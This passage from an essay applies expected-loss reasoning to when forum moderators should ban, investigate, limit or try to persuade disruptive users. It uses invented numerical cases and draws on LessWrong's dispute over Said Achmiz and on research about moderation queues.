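An investigation can also end in the opposite mistake, with the moderators leaving a disruptive user in place. Call the chance of this q, and call the harm that the user then does before anyone looks at the case again M. An immediate ban can't lead to this mistake, so it counts against investigating:

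(p₀ − p₁) × L > h × t + c + q × M

The moderators could also do nothing, which has an expected loss of (1 − p₀) × M. If they have no time to investigate, a ban is better than doing nothing when p₀ is less than M / (L + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the moderators need to think the user is more likely than not to be disruptive. If a wrongful ban is four times as bad as doing nothing about a disruptive user, they need to be more than 80 percent sure.

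Posner points out that ordinary civil courts treat wrongly ruling for the plaintiff and wrongly ruling for the defendant as equally bad, while criminal courts let many guilty people go to avoid convicting a few innocent ones. But a court that had to be sure of never convicting an innocent person could never convict anybody. Likewise, moderators who wait until they are certain that someone broke a norm can never enforce it.

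### Two invented cases

Every figure in this table is hypothetical. The first user has a new account and has written a few poor comments. The second has contributed for ten years, and some authors avoid the forum because of them.

| Quantity | New account | Ten-year contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an immediate ban is wrongful (p₀) | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of a wrongful ban after investigating (p₁) | 10% | 15% |
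| Chance of leaving a disruptive user in place (q) | 10% | 5% |
| Loss from a wrongful ban (L) | 20 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Harm from a disruptive user left in place (M) | 15 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Expected harm while waiting (h) | 4 hours a month | 50 hours a month |
| Length of the investigation (t) | Half a month | 3 months |
| Time spent investigating (c) | 5 hours | 150 hours |

L is small for the new account because most newcomers write little and soon leave. The contributor's ten years matter only as evidence of what they will do next. Habryka wrote in 2023 that he gave seniority some weight, but no more for ten years than for five.

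The next table gives the expected loss in hours from each choice. Doubling the harm per month doubles both h and M.

| Assumptions | New account: ban now | New account: do nothing | New account: investigate | Contributor: ban now | Contributor: do nothing | Contributor: investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 12 | 10.5 | 800 | 1,200 | 700 |
| Loss from a wrongful ban doubled | 8 | 12 | 12.5 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
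| Harm per month doubled | 4 | 24 | 14 | 800 | 2,400 | 950 |
| Both doubled | 8 | 24 | 16 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 1,250 |

An immediate ban is the best choice for the new account in every row. The investigation alone takes five hours, more than the four hours the moderators can expect to lose by being wrong. A full investigation would not become the best choice even if newcomers were much more valuable, because once a wrongful ban meant losing more than 60 hours, the moderators would do better to leave the account alone.

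The contributor's case is much closer. Investigating is better than an immediate ban by 100 hours, and doubling the loss from a wrongful ban makes an immediate ban much worse. But if the harm per month doubles instead, an immediate ban is better by 150 hours. Two moderators who disagree only about the monthly harm could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

Davis and Habryka disagree about the size of h. In *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, Davis writes of minor corrections, "We're not going to run out of paper." If an extra critical comment does almost no harm, h is close to zero and moderators can take as long as they like. If it wears authors out, as Habryka believes, waiting does a lot of harm.

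The harm also varies from one comment to the next. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the harm from a post awaiting review as proportional to how many people view it, which nobody can predict perfectly but which becomes less uncertain over time. On a forum, a hostile comment under a popular new post may do most of its harm within a day, while one in an old thread can wait longer for review.

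### A second look

Moderators can also consult colleagues, which is a middle course between a snap decision and a full investigation. An EA Forum moderator once approved a newcomer's post without realising how differently other readers might take it. The moderators removed the post less than 12 hours later and banned its author. The moderator who had approved it then resolved to check doubtful first posts with colleagues before approving them.

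Suppose a colleague spends 15 minutes taking a second look at the new account's case. This lowers the chance of a wrongful ban from 20 to 15 percent but creates a 2 percent chance of leaving a disruptive user in place. The expected loss falls from 4 hours to 3.55, so the second look is worthwhile even though the full investigation isn't.

Time spent on one case also delays the others. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a large platform where software can judge a post itself or send it to a human reviewer. Reviewers are more reliable, but each post sent to them makes the queue longer. The proposed rule sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from relying on software is greater than the estimated loss from the added congestion. Losses then grow roughly with the square root of how long posts stay visible, whereas using only software or only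 reviewers can make them grow in direct proportion to that time.

Lykouris and Weng also show that a reviewer's time is sometimes better spent on a post whose true harm is harder to predict than on one that looks more borderline. For forum moderators, this means that even a difficult case may not deserve a long investigation if nothing they could find out is likely to change their minds.

### How long is too long?

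In the contributor's case, an immediate ban has an expected loss of 800 hours, so no investigation can save more than that. Each month of investigation adds 50 hours of harm and takes 50 hours of moderators' time. Even an investigation certain to reach the right answer would therefore have to finish within eight months to be better than an immediate ban. An extra month is justified only if it reduces the expected loss from error by at least 100 hours, for instance by lowering the chance of a wrongful ban by five percentage points.

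Deliberation tends to yield less as it goes on. In 2023, after years of arguing with Achmiz, Habryka's best guess was that Achmiz's comments did LessWrong more harm than good, though he wrote that this was "not super obvious to me". More years of similar argument were unlikely to settle the question. In *Preliminary Verdict (but not “operationalization” of verdict)*, the team announced that it would limit the time it spent negotiating with the two men, but it didn't say what the limit was.

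The moderators were also trying to persuade Achmiz to change, which the model leaves out. If success would prevent 2,000 hours of harm, as in the invented case, a 5 percent chance of success is enough to justify the roughly 100 hours Habryka spent each year. The required chance is so low that another attempt will often look sensible.

Each failed attempt to persuade a contributor should make the moderators less hopeful. Suppose they initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the contributor is persuadable, and that a persuadable person has a 50 percent chance of changing in any one year. Their chance of success is 25 percent in the first year, then falls to 17, 10, 6 and 3 percent after each successive failure. They should give up after the fourth attempt. If the alternative is a ban, they should give up sooner, because the harm continues while they try.

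### Limit first, decide later

A short, reversible limit can reduce the harm while the moderators gather evidence. Suppose a limit on the ten-year contributor prevents 80 percent of the harm during the three-month investigation, but the forum loses 20 hours a month of good contributions if the person turns out to be worth keeping. The harm during the investigation falls from 150 hours to 30. The lost contributions add 24 hours, from a 40 percent chance of losing 60. The total expected loss from investigating drops from 700 hours to 604.

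The limit matters more when the monthly harm is doubled. An immediate ban was better without the limit, at 800 hours against 950 for investigating. The limit reduces the total for investigating to 734 hours, making investigation the better choice again, so the moderators can act quickly and still think carefully.

The Supreme Court case was similar. The government could stop payments before a full hearing, and someone who won the later hearing received all the money they had missed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*. A forum limit is less reversible than it looks, because the forum can lift it but can't give back the missed conversations. Someone kept out of a debate for three months may find that everyone else has moved on.

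Daily comment limits can also prolong a quarrel. One LessWrong user thought that debating Achmiz was annoying, but that hearing from him exactly once a day indefinitely would be even more annoying. A daily cap reduces the number of comments without ending the argument, so the other person has to keep coming back to it.

The larger danger is that the moderators keep imposing short limits and never reach a decision. Suppose the contributor behaves well during each limit but relapses afterwards, and the moderators spend 60 hours justifying each new limit. After five rounds they have spent 300 hours, twice as long as the investigation would have taken. They may know little more than they did after the first relapse, unless they decided beforehand what would count as improvement.

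A public quarrel can also delay a decision to ban someone. In *Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away*, Sting quotes Habryka's best guess that the team would have banned Achmiz somewhat earlier without his conflict with Sabien. Habryka thought Achmiz's behaviour in that conflict was among his most understandable, because Habryka had himself been drawn into similar conflicts with Sabien. So the dispute that took the most moderator time may have produced some of the least useful evidence about Achmiz.

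### What would it be worth to pay someone to stop?

Moderators rarely estimate these costs in money, but Habryka came close in 2023. While users were arguing about the rate limit, he said he had suggested offering Achmiz $10,000 to $100,000 to change his commenting style or to comment less in some contexts. He wanted it to be a trade and not a public humiliation, but the team imposed the rate limit instead. Habryka also thought that Achmiz's overall contribution to the problems Habryka cared about had probably been quite positive, and had recently recommended him for a grant.

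Habryka defended the lower figure by pointing to the cost of arguing. He estimated that the decision had already taken two and a half weeks of staff time, from engineers who could earn about $270,000 a year elsewhere. That comes to roughly $13,000. He would rather have given Achmiz the money than spent the time, if they could have agreed on a deal.

One user was astonished that a forum would consider paying someone even a dollar to behave differently, and objected that others could earn a large sum by being annoying but not quite annoying enough to ban. Habryka wasn't very worried. He thought perhaps 100 people used LessWrong as much as Achmiz and had contributed a similar amount, so paying each $10,000 would cost about $1 million, less than Lightcone's annual budget. Compensation seemed reasonable to him because he saw the forum as part of a professional community in which losing access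 can hurt someone's work.

The first user found the large sums less confusing after thinking of LessWrong as a professional community. Another participant still thought the plan would create terrible incentives and be hard to tell apart from nepotism. That is a strong objection even if only 100 people could ever qualify, because their conduct matters most, and paying them would teach them that moderators reward whoever takes a lot of time and effort to argue with.

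The offer still gives a rough idea of how much harm Habryka wanted to prevent. At $270,000 for a 2,000-hour working year, an hour costs $135, so he was willing to consider paying the equivalent of about 74 to 740 hours. The top of that range is ten times the bottom, even though he knew the case as well as anyone. In the invented example, doubling the monthly harm was enough to reverse the decision.

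### Costs that are hard to count

A ban can discourage other members from writing, and the forum can lose more from this chilling effect than from losing the banned person. If an unexplained ban led 100 regular members to write for one hour less each month, the forum would lose 1,200 hours of writing in a year. This could happen even if the ban was right, because the other members can't see why the moderators imposed it. Including these hours would raise the expected loss from banning the contributor immediately from 800 to 2,000 hours, making investigation much the better choice.

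A long investigation won't stop members from holding back useful posts if they still can't tell what is forbidden. Posner explains that an unclear law against one activity also discourages useful activities that resemble it. On a forum, those would include sincere requests for examples.

Authors who leave without saying so add to the harm from waiting. If 20 authors each write one fewer post a year because of a commenter, and each post would have been worth 20 hours to its readers, the forum loses 400 hours a year. Members who dislike a ban may also leave. The decision about Achmiz dismayed Alicorn, a longtime LessWrong author, who expected to have "a bad taste in my mouth" when visiting the site.

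Some hours of moderation are more draining than others, because moderators get tired of a dispute. Arnold wrote during the 2023 argument that he was mostly burnt out from it and couldn't follow it up as he would have liked. Habryka wrote in a footnote to the ban that he and his colleagues would have had little interest in investing further in LessWrong if Achmiz's kind of culture had taken hold there. The strain is greatest on small teams. A 150-hour investigation would take the EA Forum's staff about two and a half weeks if they did nothing else, based on Cheng's estimate of how many they are.

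A small chance of losing the whole forum can outweigh everything else in the model. If a forum is worth 100,000 hours to its users and one commenter creates a 1 percent chance each year of destroying it, the expected loss is 1,000 hours a year. Arnold wrote in 2023 that this had been "a very live fear" when the new LessWrong began, but that the site had since become more stable. If he was right, delay was more dangerous in 2018, when the moderators stopped at a warning, than it was later, when they were writing tens of thousands of words.

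### Arguing about the decision afterwards

Reopening a decision also takes moderators time and effort. Courts usually refuse to hear the same claim twice, and Posner thinks they are right. If one party wins the first trial and the other wins the second, nobody knows which result was correct. Unless there is reason to trust the second trial more, it adds expense without making the outcome more accurate.

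This supports Habryka's wish to avoid relitigation, but there are two exceptions. First, a second review deserves more trust if it is more thorough, as the EA Forum panel's review of dstudioscode's ban was. Second, courts usually decide whether something happened, while moderators want to know how someone will behave. Posner contrasts lawsuits with advertising campaigns, which a company can sensibly repeat after a failure because customers' tastes change. Commenters can change too, so moderators who reconsider a case after a year may reach a different answer without either answer being wrong.

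A long explanation might prevent some of these arguments. Habryka hoped that his announcement would save effort in later disputes, since he had similar concerns about a few other users. If it took 60 hours and saves ten hours in each of six later cases, it saves as much time as it took. But one reader suggested that its length might be counterproductive, and thought a few paragraphs of airtight logic would be more convincing. Another supported the ban and hoped that Habryka would make similar decisions "at a much lower cost of your time".

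### What nobody has measured

No forum has published good estimates of most of the numbers in this model. To estimate p₀ and p₁, somebody would have to re-examine a random sample of old decisions without knowing how they turned out. Appealed decisions aren't a random sample, because people with prominent defenders are more likely to get an appeal. The harm per month, the value of what a banned critic would have written, and the number of authors who left quietly are also unknown.

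Sting proposed a way to compare the two sides of the Achmiz case. If the authors who had left because of Achmiz had more than his 17,000 karma between them, Sting thought this would at least be a strong argument for the ban. Anyone could check this, but karma is a poor measure of value. Habryka had pointed out in 2023 that a post can gain hundreds of points because someone linked to it on Twitter, and that comments at +70 are common while those at −70 are very rare. Karma also measures what people wrote in the past, while the moderators need to know what the forum would lose in future.

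Posner admits that estimates of this kind "will rarely yield better than crude approximations". Crude figures are good enough for the new account, since an immediate ban stayed the best choice when the harm and the loss doubled, but not for the ten-year contributor. Moderators can estimate the loss of their own time most easily, and they feel it directly, while most of the loss from a wrongful ban falls on other people and is never seen. Tired moderators are therefore likely to underestimate the loss from deciding too soon.
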